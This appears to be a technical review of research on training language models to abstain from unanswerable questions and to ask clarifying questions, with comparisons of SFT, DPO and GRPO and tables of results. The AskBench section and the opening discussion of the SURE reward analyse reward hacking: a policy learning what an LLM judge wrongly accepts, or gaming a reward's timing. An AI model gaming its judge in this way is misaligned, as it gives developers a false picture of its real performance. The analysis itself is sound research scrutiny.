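A model that identifies the missing condition in sentence 10 receives a reward of 0.625 if it abstains after 40 sentences and about 0.92 if it abstains after 12. Correct outcomes always receive more than 0.5 and wrong ones never do, so a short wrong response cannot receive a higher reward than a long correct one.

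The reward has a weakness when all replies in a group wrongly answer an incomplete question. A reply that never mentions the missing condition earns 0.5, while one that mentions it in sentence 10 of 40 and answers anyway earns 0.125, so training favours the first reply. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the missing condition later. In practice, the trained models mostly wrote shorter traces and mentioned it at about the same point as before, though the 8B model did so earlier.

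Tsvilodub and colleagues compared SURE with a reward for correctness alone and with one that also penalised length. The first two columns of the table below show averages for three models of about 4 billion parameters on AbstentionBench, excluding subjective and false-premise questions. The trace lengths, in tokens, cover four models and a wider test set.

| Reward | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions | Trace, unanswerable | Trace, answerable |
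|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69% | 72% | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Correctness | 85% | 69% | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Correctness and length | 84% | 64% | 243 | 275 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 | 689 |

SURE roughly halved the length of reasoning traces on unanswerable questions without lowering accuracy on this test, but it improved abstention only half as much as the correctness reward did. Across both of the study's benchmarks, accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points with SURE, 2 with the correctness reward alone and 9 with the length penalty. Models trained with SURE lengthened their reasoning more than those trained with the length penalty when a prompt stressed the task's importance.

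On school mathematics, rewarding correctness alone did at least as well as SURE in seven of eight comparisons (accuracy and abstention for each of four models), though some differences were tiny. The exception was Phi-4-mini's abstention rate, which was 79% with SURE and 69% with correctness alone. SURE therefore mainly saves computation at inference time, and there is only weak evidence that it improves abstention more than a plain correctness reward does.

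The three smaller models became less accurate on complete school problems late in SURE training. They answered 92 to 95% correctly partway through, but 72 to 76% by the end. Over the same period, abstention rates rose by about 5 points in two of the models and fell by 4 in the other.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested the method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, which doesn't retrain the model. A simple classifier monitors the model's internal activations during reasoning. If the classifier predicts that the question is unanswerable, it ends the reasoning and instructs the model to abstain. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the method had an abstention accuracy of 79%, the same as with the prompt alone, compared with 83% for SURE. It also wrongly declined 33% of answerable questions, compared with 18% for SURE. Tsvilodub and colleagues leave a comparison with SFT on examples of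 correct abstention to future work.

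## Preference pairs that teach clarifying questions

Ordinary preference comparisons can discourage clarifying questions. When an owner asks what dose of a drug to give a dog, a rater might compare the replies "100 mg" and "How much does she weigh?" The first is a finished answer. The second helps only after the owner gives the dog's weight and the model works out the dose, and the rater never sees those later turns. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why assistants tend to guess what the user means.

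### Early evidence

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people in conversations about emotional support, teaching and persuasion. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model wrote its own from the same conversation history. GPT-4 classified the messages. Human supporters asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

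To find the cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B with SFT on UltraChat, a set of chat conversations, and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten checkpoints in each stage and used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model asked at the same points as the human supporter. Agreement showed no trend during SFT but fell steadily during DPO, with a correlation of −0.78 between training steps and agreement on clarifying questions.

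Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% of the model's messages after SFT to 0.9% after DPO, so the fall in agreement doesn't mean that DPO made the model ask less. With so few questions, the margins of error on the agreement estimates (0.12 after SFT and 0.10 after DPO) are larger than the estimates themselves. The DPO run also started from the SFT checkpoint with the highest agreement, so chance alone could explain part of the fall.

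The preference data give more direct evidence. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, against 18.4% of rejected ones, though these figures include all questions, not only clarifying ones. The problem also occurs with human preferences, not just synthetic ones like UltraFeedback's. In Llama 7B models trained on human comparisons, average agreement over clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements fell by about 40% after either DPO or PPO.

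Asking more often is not enough either, because the questions must also come at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions where necessary, it did so in 1.2% of its messages, but its timing matched the human supporters' no better than chance.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues proposed continuing the conversation before labelling the reply. Their example is the question "Who is the highest paid football player?" GPT-4 answered for soccer, naming Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, while Gemini answered for American football, naming Joe Burrow.

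Suppose two users ask the same question about a football player, but one means the soccer player Ronaldo and the other means Burrow, who plays American football. If the soccer fan sees only the first replies, they will probably prefer "Ronaldo" to any clarifying question, because it is already the answer they wanted. The American football fan will prefer "Burrow" for the same reason. If the labels follow the majority, the model learns to assume whichever sport more raters had in mind.

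Under future-turn labelling, each user first answers the model's question, and the model then replies again. The score of a reply is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right],$$

where k is the number of users, y_i is the answer that user i expected and ŷ_i is the one the model finally gave.

| First reply | Soccer fan gets | American football fan gets | Score |
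|---|---|---|---|
| "Cristiano Ronaldo" | Ronaldo | Ronaldo | 1/2 |
| "Joe Burrow" | Burrow | Burrow | 1/2 |
| "This year or of all time?" | Ronaldo | Ronaldo | 1/2 |
| "Soccer or American football?" | Ronaldo | Burrow | 1 |

The question about the sport scores highest. The question about the period ties with the direct answers, and ties go to the direct answer so that the model doesn't ask needlessly. If the model knew nothing about pay in American football, even the question about the sport would score 1/2, and the direct answer would be preferred. The label depends on what the model can do with the user's reply, the same condition that Tang, Tomov and colleagues set in their example about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*.

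Simulated users made these preference pairs affordable to collect. Zhang and colleagues took questions to which human annotators had given several answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A fine-tuned model wrote those users' replies to clarifying questions during training, and GPT-4 wrote them during testing.

They first used SFT to train three models on about 8,000 clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then had each model write six candidate questions for every prompt and used DPO to train it on pairs of these. In one DPO run, they labelled the pairs by outcome. In another, they used Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The table gives F1 scores for how closely the model's final answers match the accepted ones on AmbigQA.

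| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT, always asks first | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| DPO, single-reply labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO, future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

DPO with future-turn labels scored 5 to 7 points higher than SFT and 4 to 6 points higher than DPO with single-reply labels. The two DPO runs used the same candidates and differed only in the labels, so comparing them isolates the labels' effect. The comparison with SFT is less controlled, because DPO also used about 65,000 additional prompts with known answers and the researchers didn't try SFT on the preferred questions alone.

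Every candidate in these runs was a question, so the results show that a single-reply reward model is poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. They don't test the original suspicion that it scores answers higher than questions.

The gain over SFT was just as large on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should be little to clarify. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. But the simulated users are given the answer they are supposed to want, and their replies can still hint at it even though the researchers discarded any that contained it. A real user who asks about the highest-paid player doesn't know who it is, so part of the gain may not carry over to real conversations.

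### Deciding whether to ask

In a second experiment, the candidates included a direct answer, so the model also had to learn when to ask. DPO raised F1 by 1 to 4 points over SFT on the same mixture of questions and answers. The models asked clarifying questions on 56 to 61% of prompts after DPO, compared with 12 to 43% before.

The trained Llama 2 model was little better than chance at deciding when to ask. Its decisions matched human labels of which prompts were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, and its F1 was 24.3. Random decisions with the same overall rate of asking matched the labels 52.1% of the time and gave an F1 of 23.4. A separate classifier, trained by SFT only to decide whether to ask, matched the labels 59.0% of the time, but using its decisions instead of Llama 2's lowered F1 slightly, to 23.9.

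The models that always asked had much higher F1 scores than these, because F1 doesn't count the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalises long conversations, reports that accurate models do not always have a good policy for when to ask and when to stop. Llama 4 Scout, for example, usually worked out what the user meant but lost points for taking too many turns.

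### Contrasting asking with answering

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds the choice between asking and answering into the preference pairs. Its method, action-based contrastive self-training (ACT), starts from a small set of conversations in which the assistant sometimes asks and sometimes answers. The assistant's actual reply is the chosen one, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected reply that does the opposite, asking if the assistant answered and answering if it asked.

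In one example, a user of a database says, "Show me information about airports related to the Robinson R-22 aircraft." The chosen reply asks what information the user wants, and the rejected reply is a database query that computes an average. ACT then updates this pair during training:

1. The model in training writes its own reply, and a classifier decides whether it asks or answers.
2. If the model answers when it should have asked, its reply replaces Gemini's as the rejected one.
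3. If it asks, a simulated user responds, here by requesting the average total number of passengers. The conversation continues until the model gives an answer.
4. If the final query returns the right result, the whole exchange becomes the chosen reply. If the query is wrong, for example because it looks up the maximum, the exchange becomes the rejected reply.
5. A DPO step trains the model on the updated pair.

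When an exchange fails, the fourth step produces a pair in which both responses ask a question, unlike the starting pair. This teaches the model to prefer a question that leads to the right answer over one that doesn't.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, which had been made from the same starting model as in the *Grounding Gaps* experiment, with SFT and DPO on the same two datasets. They used three tasks: PACIFIC (questions about financial tables and text), Abg-CoQA (questions about a passage), and AmbigSQL (database requests, half of which a language model had made ambiguous).

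In a preprint of the same paper, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) also tried DPO on a common type of pair, in which the preferred reply comes from a stronger model (here Gemini Ultra) and the rejected reply from a weaker one (here Gemini Pro). Each cell below gives the score for choosing correctly between asking and answering, then the score for the final answer after any clarification.

| Task | Training conversations | SFT | DPO, stronger over weaker | ACT |
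|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACIFIC | 50 | 69.0, 61.3 | 59.4, 45.2 | 82.2, 61.9 |
| PACIFIC | 100 | 82.3, 60.3 | 61.3, 31.5 | 86.0, 62.0 |
| PACIFIC | 250 | 86.9, 63.3 | 87.7, 62.5 | 89.6, 65.7 |
| Abg-CoQA | 50 | 44.6, 64.2 | 49.0, 62.7 | 52.3, 68.8 |
| Abg-CoQA | 100 | 52.6, 69.4 | 49.9, 64.5 | 51.1, 71.4 |
| Abg-CoQA | 250 | 53.5, 66.2 | 46.8, 70.9 | 53.3, 75.1 |
| AmbigSQL | 50 | 77.4, 21.9 | 72.1, 35.9 | 80.8, 43.6 |
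| AmbigSQL | 100 | 97.2, 43.3 | 97.0, 45.3 | 99.2, 48.0 |
| AmbigSQL | 250 | 99.8, 51.0 | 99.9, 47.0 | 99.9, 52.3 |

ACT's main advantage is good performance from few examples. It gave the best final answers in all nine settings, but its lead over SFT ranged from 0.6 to 21.7 points. On AmbigSQL, the lead shrank from 21.7 points with 50 conversations to 4.7 with 100 and 1.3 with 250. SFT on all 14,000 available conversations scored 63.1, almost 11 points more than ACT with 250. Chen and colleagues did not run ACT on the full set, but they expect SFT to start catching up when data from the same task are plentiful.

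Abg-CoQA shows no such narrowing, but its results are weak evidence about asking. Most of its questions are clear, and a model that never asked would score about 47 for choosing between asking and answering. None of the methods did much better than that, so ACT's better final answers probably come from answering more accurately. The SFT baseline's score at 250 conversations also rose from 59.8 in the preprint to 66.2 in the published version, which cut ACT's lead from about 15 points to 9.

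The stronger-over-weaker pairs were a weak baseline because they reward the model for sounding like Gemini Ultra, whether or not Gemini Ultra was right to ask. Gemini Ultra, which supplied the preferred replies, was worse than Gemini Pro at choosing between asking and answering on AmbigSQL. When prompted with ten examples, Gemini Ultra chose correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 81.8% for Gemini Pro.

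### Which parts of ACT matter

Removing parts of ACT gives a fairer test of DPO. The next table shows the results on PACIFIC with 50 conversations. The last column covers only conversations in which the model asked something, so each row is scored on a somewhat different set.

| Training | Ask or answer | Final answer | Final answer after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen actions | 63.2 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
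| DPO on fixed pairs of asking and answering | 74.8 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| The same, with the model's own replies | 81.4 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Full ACT, with a simulated user | 82.2 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

Ordinary DPO on the fixed pairs made the model almost 6 points better at deciding when to ask, but slightly worse at giving the right answer. Sampling the model's own replies accounted for most of the remaining improvement in that decision. The simulated user hardly affected that decision, but improved the answers the model gave after asking by 7 points. This makes sense because only the simulated conversations train the model on what happens after its own questions.

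The ablation leaves out SFT on the model's own successful conversations, so some of the benefit could come from selecting good conversations rather than contrasting them with bad ones.

ACT doesn't need people to label when the assistant should have asked. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels of the PACIFIC replies as questions or answers matched the existing labels 98.5% of the time. Training on 50 conversations with Gemini's labels gave scores of 80.1 for the decision to ask or answer and 61.1 for the final answer, close to the original results. The method still assumes that the assistant in the training data was right to ask, which Chen and colleagues call its biggest limitation.

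### What DPO adds to a good questioner

A model can also learn what to ask from a teacher that chooses questions by calculation. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026), in *BALAR*, built such a teacher from Qwen2.5-32B. The program keeps a probability for each possible state of affairs and picks the question with the largest expected information gain:

$$I(q) = H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(\pi_{q,y})\right].$$

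H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. π is the current probabilities, and π_{q,y} is the probabilities after the user answers y to question q. If a headache is equally likely to be a migraine or a tension headache, a question whose answer shows which it is gains one bit, while a question that both kinds of patient would answer the same way gains nothing.

The student, Llama 3.1 8B, first learned through SFT to copy the teacher's case summary and next question. DPO then continued from the SFT model, with the highest-gain question as the chosen reply and the lowest-gain question as the rejected one. The teacher asks the highest-gain question, so SFT had already trained the student to imitate the chosen replies. DPO added an example of a poor question at the same point in the conversation.

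Echarghaoui and colleagues tested the students on iCraft-MD, a set of 140 patient cases with multiple-choice questions. Each student asked 25 questions, and then either the student or a separate copy of Qwen chose the final answer.

| Training | Accuracy, Qwen answers | Accuracy, student answers | Different questions out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 52.9% | 2.3 |
| SFT | 72.9% | 63.5% | 5.1 |
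| SFT, then DPO | 74.8% | 62.9% | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement came from SFT. DPO raised the score by 1.9 points when Qwen answered and lowered it by 0.6 when the student did. Each test had 70 patients, so 1.9 points is between one and two patients. The figures average 18 runs, but the runs all reuse the same 140 patients, so they provide less evidence than 18 independent runs would. Reinforcement learning from the same SFT model did about as well as DPO, scoring 75.6% when Qwen answered and 63.9% when the student did.

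DPO made a clearer difference to the variety of the questions, although even the DPO student mostly repeated itself. Accuracy may understate the value of that variety, because many of the cases need little extra information. Qwen answered two thirds of them correctly even with the untrained student, which asked only roughly two different questions per case.

In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2026) found a larger benefit from DPO when the model learned from its own conversations instead of a teacher's. Their tasks depend on preferences that the user hasn't mentioned. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe may be vegetarian. For each task, the model held ten conversations with a simulated user. They ranked the conversations by how likely an untrained model was to give an ideal reply after reading each one. The SFT baseline was trained to imitate only the best conversations, while DPO used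 both the best and the worst.

This experiment is close to the comparison of objectives that the TruthRL and ACT experiments lack, because its two methods both used the model's own conversations, filtered by the same score. GPT-4 compared each trained model's final reply with the untrained model's, in both orders because it tended to favour the first reply.

| Training | Win rate, Mistral 7B | Win rate, Gemma 7B |
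|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best conversations | 73.8% | 77.8% |
| DPO without SFT | 61.3% | 56.6% |
| SFT, then DPO, in each round | 83.2% | 81.5% |

DPO alone was much worse than SFT, but combining them beat either alone. Dou and Liu attribute DPO's poor result to noise in the automatically generated conversations, which SFT reduces by first teaching the model to ask sensible questions. Their method also trains on the final replies, so not all of the gain comes from better questions. Without the part that contrasts good and bad questions, Mistral's win rate was 77.5%, so that part accounts for about 6 of the 9 points gained over SFT. BALAR's gain was smaller, possibly because its SFT data already contained a much larger model's best questions, which left DPO less to correct.

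## Reinforcement learning with simulated users: AskBench and IntentRL

Simulated users, which helped to build the preference pairs in the last section, can also take part in reinforcement learning directly. The model asks a question, reads the simulated user's reply and earns a reward at each turn. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a model this way and compared it with SFT on a new benchmark, AskBench.

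### How AskBench works

AskBench starts from exam questions with known answers, 100 each from Math500 (mathematics), MedQA (medical exams), GPQA and BBH (varied reasoning problems). A language model removes or blurs details in each question and records them in a checklist, usually of three or four items.

One original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes and hypertension who has acute chest pain, gives his ECG findings, and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The altered version says only that a patient has chest pain and asks for a diagnosis based on the ECG. Its checklist contains the patient's age and medical history, the sudden onset of the pain, and the ECG pattern. A second set of 400 questions keeps every detail but adds confident false claims, which the model must correct before it answers.

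A frozen judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, decides whether each of the model's messages is a question or a final answer, marks the answers, and plays the user. As the user, it knows all the missing details but is instructed to reveal only what the model asks for. The model has three turns and must answer on the last.

The same judge supplies the training reward:

| Turn | The model's message | Reward |
|---|---|---|
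| Before the last | Final answer | −2 |
| Before the last | Question about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Question about some of the items | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Question about every item | 1 |
| Last | Correct answer | 1 |
| Last | Wrong answer | −1 |
| Last | Another question | −2 |

Suppose the model first asks for the patient's age and medical history. That covers two of the four items and earns 0.8. The simulated user replies that he is 65 and has diabetes and high blood pressure, but doesn't mention the ECG. The model then asks when the pain began and what the ECG shows, which earns another 0.8. On the last turn it gives the correct diagnosis and earns 1, for a total of 2.6.

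The model would have earned −2 for naming the right diagnosis immediately, and 0.6 for asking the same two questions and then giving a wrong diagnosis. These rewards strongly discourage guessing, but every training question had something missing or false, so the model never practised on requests it should simply answer.

### Asking better and answering better

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics and medical questions altered in the same way. They trained their SFT baseline, which they call preliminary, to imitate dialogues from the same pipeline. In the table, coverage is the share of dialogues in which the model had obtained every checklist item before answering. A dialogue counts as having a needless question if the model kept asking after it had obtained every item. The fourth column of figures shows average accuracy on the original, complete questions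 from the four sets. HealthBench is a set of open-ended health conversations graded against checklists.

| Model | Accuracy, incomplete questions | Coverage | Needless questions | Accuracy, complete questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 55.7% | 0.526 |
| Qwen, SFT | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% | 58.4% | 0.247 |
| Qwen, GRPO | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 74.3% | 0.606 |
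| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 0.649 |

SFT achieved most of GRPO's improvement in asking, raising coverage by 36.5 points compared with 46.5 for GRPO, though it also produced more needless questions. The larger difference is in accuracy on incomplete questions, where GRPO leads SFT by 19 points.

Most of that lead has little to do with asking, because GRPO also leads SFT by 16 points on complete questions, where nothing is missing. We can estimate how much missing details lower each model's accuracy by subtracting its accuracy on incomplete questions from its accuracy on complete ones. The drop is 22.5 points for the untrained model, 15.9 after SFT and 12.8 after GRPO. By this rough measure, SFT achieved about two thirds of GRPO's improvement in coping with missing information. The untrained model reached 49.1% accuracy and 50.3% coverage when prompted to question the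 user as an expert would, so the SFT baseline is also fairly weak.

SFT more than halved the HealthBench score, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that imitation generalises poorly. The drop may instead come from the format of the training targets. The pipeline ends its dialogues with a brief justification and a line beginning "Final Answer:", and a model that copies this style would miss many of the points on a HealthBench checklist. On BBH, which the training data also didn't cover, SFT raised accuracy from 50.6% to 56.6%.

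GRPO also had a drawback, as it made the model less likely to answer clear requests directly. Zhao and colleagues used IN3 to test whether the model could tell vague requests from clear ones. The share of vague requests on which it asked something rose from 64.7% to 94.1%, but the share of clear requests it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 vague and 8 clear requests, in which case the number of clear requests answered directly would have fallen from eight to five. One would expect the model to ask more after training on questions that always need a query.

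The asking behaviour did carry over to QuestBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems that are each missing one value. Accuracy rose from 32.0% to 53.9% and coverage from 37.9% to 83.5%, under the same judge and three-turn rules.

### Are the gains on complete questions real?

On the original MedQA questions, GRPO raised accuracy from 65.3% to 93.6%, almost level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second model, trained on the questions with false claims, scored 99.2% on MedQA, and its accuracy on GPQA rose from 30.9% to 78.1%. These would be extraordinary gains in knowledge for a 7-billion-parameter model after 500 training steps on mathematics and medical questions.

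Other results in the same paper make them hard to believe. The false-claim questions contain all the information in the originals. On the MedQA versions, the second model corrected every false claim in 96.9% of cases but gave the right answer in only 56.6%. On the GPQA versions, it corrected every claim in 78.3% of cases and was right in 32.3%. The false claims may still have misled it, but a model that can answer 99% of the original questions shouldn't lose more than 40 points after correcting them.

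Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, because a multiple-choice reply counted as wrong unless it ended with a single explicit option. The judge is a more serious concern, because the same model provided the reward and graded the single-turn tests and HealthBench. A policy trained against one judge for hundreds of steps can learn what that judge accepts. This would favour GRPO over SFT, which receives no reward from the judge.

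Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this risk with the same starting model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They compared several candidate judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on checklist items for medical replies. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with the panel on only 61.9% of items, and on 37.1% it gave credit that the panel refused. GPT-oss-120b agreed on 92.1%. The Qwen version may not be the one used in AskBench. The figures are also more relevant to HealthBench than to MedQA, because marking a long medical reply is harder than checking an exam answer.

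They then trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-oss-120b. Under the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical items that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part item when the reply covered only one part. AskBench has two-part items, such as "history of diabetes and hypertension".

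To check their judge, Zhao and colleagues had two other models, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, re-mark 50 dialogues on incomplete questions. Each pair of judges agreed in 96 to 98% of cases on whether the final answer was correct, but in only 60 to 80% on the checklist judgments at earlier turns. With GPT-oss-120b as judge, the GRPO model still had a higher combined score than the untrained one on incomplete questions, 0.645 compared with 0.424.

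These checks make it unlikely that the whole improvement on incomplete questions comes from gaming the judge. They don't cover MedQA, HealthBench or the SFT model, so it remains unclear how much of GRPO's lead over SFT is real. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades every reply during training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and looks for a growing gap between their scores. The same test would help here. MedQA allows an even simpler check, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key.

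### IntentRL: recorded dialogues against live ones

A research assistant that browses the web for half an hour before writing a report has more reason to ask first. Someone who requests "a report about deep research agents" may be a product manager who cares only about commercial products, in which case a report on the technical literature would waste the run. In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to ask questions before the research begins, and compared SFT with GRPO.

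IntentRL took 50 research tasks and made each request vaguer. The user's hidden wishes were the details it removed and the preferences it inferred from the checklist for grading the report. Gemini 3 Pro helped turn these into 371 recorded conversations with 2,347 turns in total.

Training data came in two stages. Stage I used the recorded conversations. The model wrote the next question, and an embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, measured how close the question was to any of the wishes worth asking about at that point. The reward was up to 2 for closeness, plus 1 if the question asked about only one thing. Stage II added conversations between the Stage I model and a simulated user, with penalties for repeated or irrelevant questions. The first repetition could turn a reward of nearly 3 into −3.

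SFT scored higher than GRPO on recorded dialogues, even though GRPO had been trained on the same scoring formula. In live conversations with the simulated user, SFT was worse at uncovering the user's wishes and produced worse final reports. Luo and colleagues give the SFT scores only in a chart, but report exact figures for GRPO and for versions of it with parts removed.

| Training | Recorded dialogues (maximum 3) | Precision, live | Recall, live | Report score |
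|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions asked | – | – | – | 39.39 |
| GRPO, both stages | 2.43 | 36.44% | 27.49% | 43.65 |
| GRPO without penalties | 2.43 | 12.67% | 15.78% | 41.96 |
| GRPO without Stage II | 2.43 | 22.89% | 20.30% | 42.89 |

Precision here is the share of questions that matched a hidden wish, and recall is the share of wishes that the model uncovered. (The paper's definitions swap the two, but its results for longer and shorter conversations fit the usual meanings.)

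Luo and colleagues explain that SFT makes a model memorise particular conversations. The model learns to predict the next word in a recorded conversation, but doesn't learn that several different questions could be useful at the same point. When a live conversation departs from the recorded ones, the model has no example to follow.

This may well be right, but SFT also had less information to learn from. When several questions were acceptable, GRPO rewarded any of them, while SFT trained only on the one in the recorded dialogue. A developer could add the others as SFT targets. GRPO also penalised bad questions, which SFT has no way to do.

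The ablations suggest that the penalties mattered a great deal. Without them, GRPO's live precision fell by almost two thirds, while its score on recorded dialogues stayed the same. SFT failed in the same way, but this model was trained entirely by reward. It even did worse than the version that had never seen a simulated conversation, so training on simulated conversations helped only when the reward penalised mistakes. Luo and colleagues didn't run a stronger SFT baseline that imitates the model's own best-scoring questions from the simulated conversations.

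The live test also favours GRPO because the simulated user decides whether a question is repetitive or irrelevant with the same embedding model and rules in testing as in training. When the researchers replaced the embedding score in the reward with an LLM judge, live precision fell to 3.56% and the report score fell to 39.65, barely above the score without any questions. The report score depends less on these rules, although the simulated user's wishes came partly from the checklist that graders apply to the report.

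Two further tests used requests that the researchers had not made vaguer. On the original tasks, asking questions before writing the report raised its score by only 1.6 points, from 45.21 to 46.76. On a benchmark with real user profiles, asking questions raised a personalisation score from 5.73 to 6.17 when Qwen's research agent wrote the reports. The score also improved for the three other agents.

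IntentRL always runs nine rounds of questions, so it learns what to ask but not when to stop. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) trains a similar assistant to decide when to stop as well. The assistant first learns through SFT when to look something up, ask or stop. GRPO then refines these choices with a simulated user and a small penalty for every question.

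### SpeakRL: when DPO does as well

Neither study compares its method with DPO, which can also learn from bad examples. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *SpeakRL*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to book hotels, trains and restaurants for users whose requests are ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 25,000 training dialogues in which the assistant asks a clarifying question and completes the task. For DPO, it also wrote versions with the same goals in which the assistant doesn't ask and the task fails. GRPO rewarded the model for following a set format and for asking a question that Claude Sonnet 4 judged to be good.

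| Training | Tasks completed | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| SFT | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 46.2% | 5.8 |

Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms both other methods. It leads SFT by 17 points but DPO by less than half a point, which is well within the variation between DPO's five test runs (a standard deviation of 3.2 points). DPO sampled nothing from the model during training. The failed dialogues were apparently enough to teach the DPO model that leaving out the question makes the booking fail, which the SFT model had not learned. This agrees with the IntentRL ablations, in which information about mistakes mattered more than live practice.

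The reward has no penalty for needless questions, and the judge gives no reward for a reply without a question. The dialogues still became shorter, so the model was not asking endlessly, but the test goals came from the same part of a booking dataset as the training dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the data, provided the reward and played the user who answered the model's questions in the test. When tested as the agent, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 44.1% of the tasks.

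### Simulated users and real people

All three studies test their models only with simulated users, who are easier to deal with than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people act as customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then repeated the tasks with the same service agent and 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more complete information at the start and showed less uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly change their approach where a person would object. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people.

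The study used a 100-point index to measure how closely simulators resemble human users. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.5, which was higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The AskBench user also differs from people because it always knows the answer and volunteers nothing, so the model has to ask for every item. A real patient with chest pain would probably mention when the pain began without being asked, and might have no idea what the ECG shows. A model trained with the AskBench user may ask a real patient for information they were about to give, and it isn't trained to handle "I don't know". People also forget to mention things. In the Ask2Decide sessions, the operators did this far more often than the language model playing the same role.

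Results can also change with the model that plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and found that its success rate differed by nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet as the user. GRPO's small lead over DPO in SpeakRL could easily reverse with a different simulator, while the 17-point lead over SFT is less likely to.

The choice of simulated user affects training as well as testing. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter user simulator on human conversations and used reinforcement learning to make it show 13 realistic kinds of behaviour at suitable moments. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, when tested with each of nine held-out user models.

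## A reference game in which imitation matches or beats reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning beat SFT at asking questions in AskBench and IntentRL, where models played the user and helped to score the questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) introduces a game in which a program answers every question correctly and fixed rules set the reward. There, SFT did better than two established reinforcement learning methods and almost exactly as well as a third that the researchers designed for the task.

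In this game, a shopper mentions an item and the assistant has to work out which one. The dialogues come from SIMMC 2.1, which extends the dataset introduced in *SIMMC 2.0* (Kottur, Moon and colleagues, 2021). A simulator generated the original shopping dialogues, about 11,000 of them, and people reworded them. The assistant gets the conversation and a list of the items the shopper could mean, with each item's brand, price, rating, sizes and position in the scene. The list doesn't include colours, so "the grey one" may not help. The assistant can ask up to three questions, each about one property, and then has to name an item.

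In one dialogue, the shopper asks about a grey jacket, and the list has eight items. Asking for the brand leaves five, asking whether the jacket is on the left or right leaves two, and asking whether it is at the top or bottom leaves one.

### What a question is worth

A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and each question costs 0.1. A guess among n equally likely items is right with probability 1/n, so it is worth 2/n − 1 on average. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general formula for the net value of a question q:

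$$\text{Net value}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[V(b_y)\right] - V(b) - c.$$

V(b) is the expected reward of the best answer given the assistant's current belief state b, V(b_y) is the same quantity after the user replies y, and c is the penalty for asking.

With two items left, a guess has an expected reward of 0. A question that separates them guarantees a reward of 1, which the 0.1 penalty for asking reduces to 0.9. With one item left, naming it immediately earns 1, while asking first leaves only 0.9.

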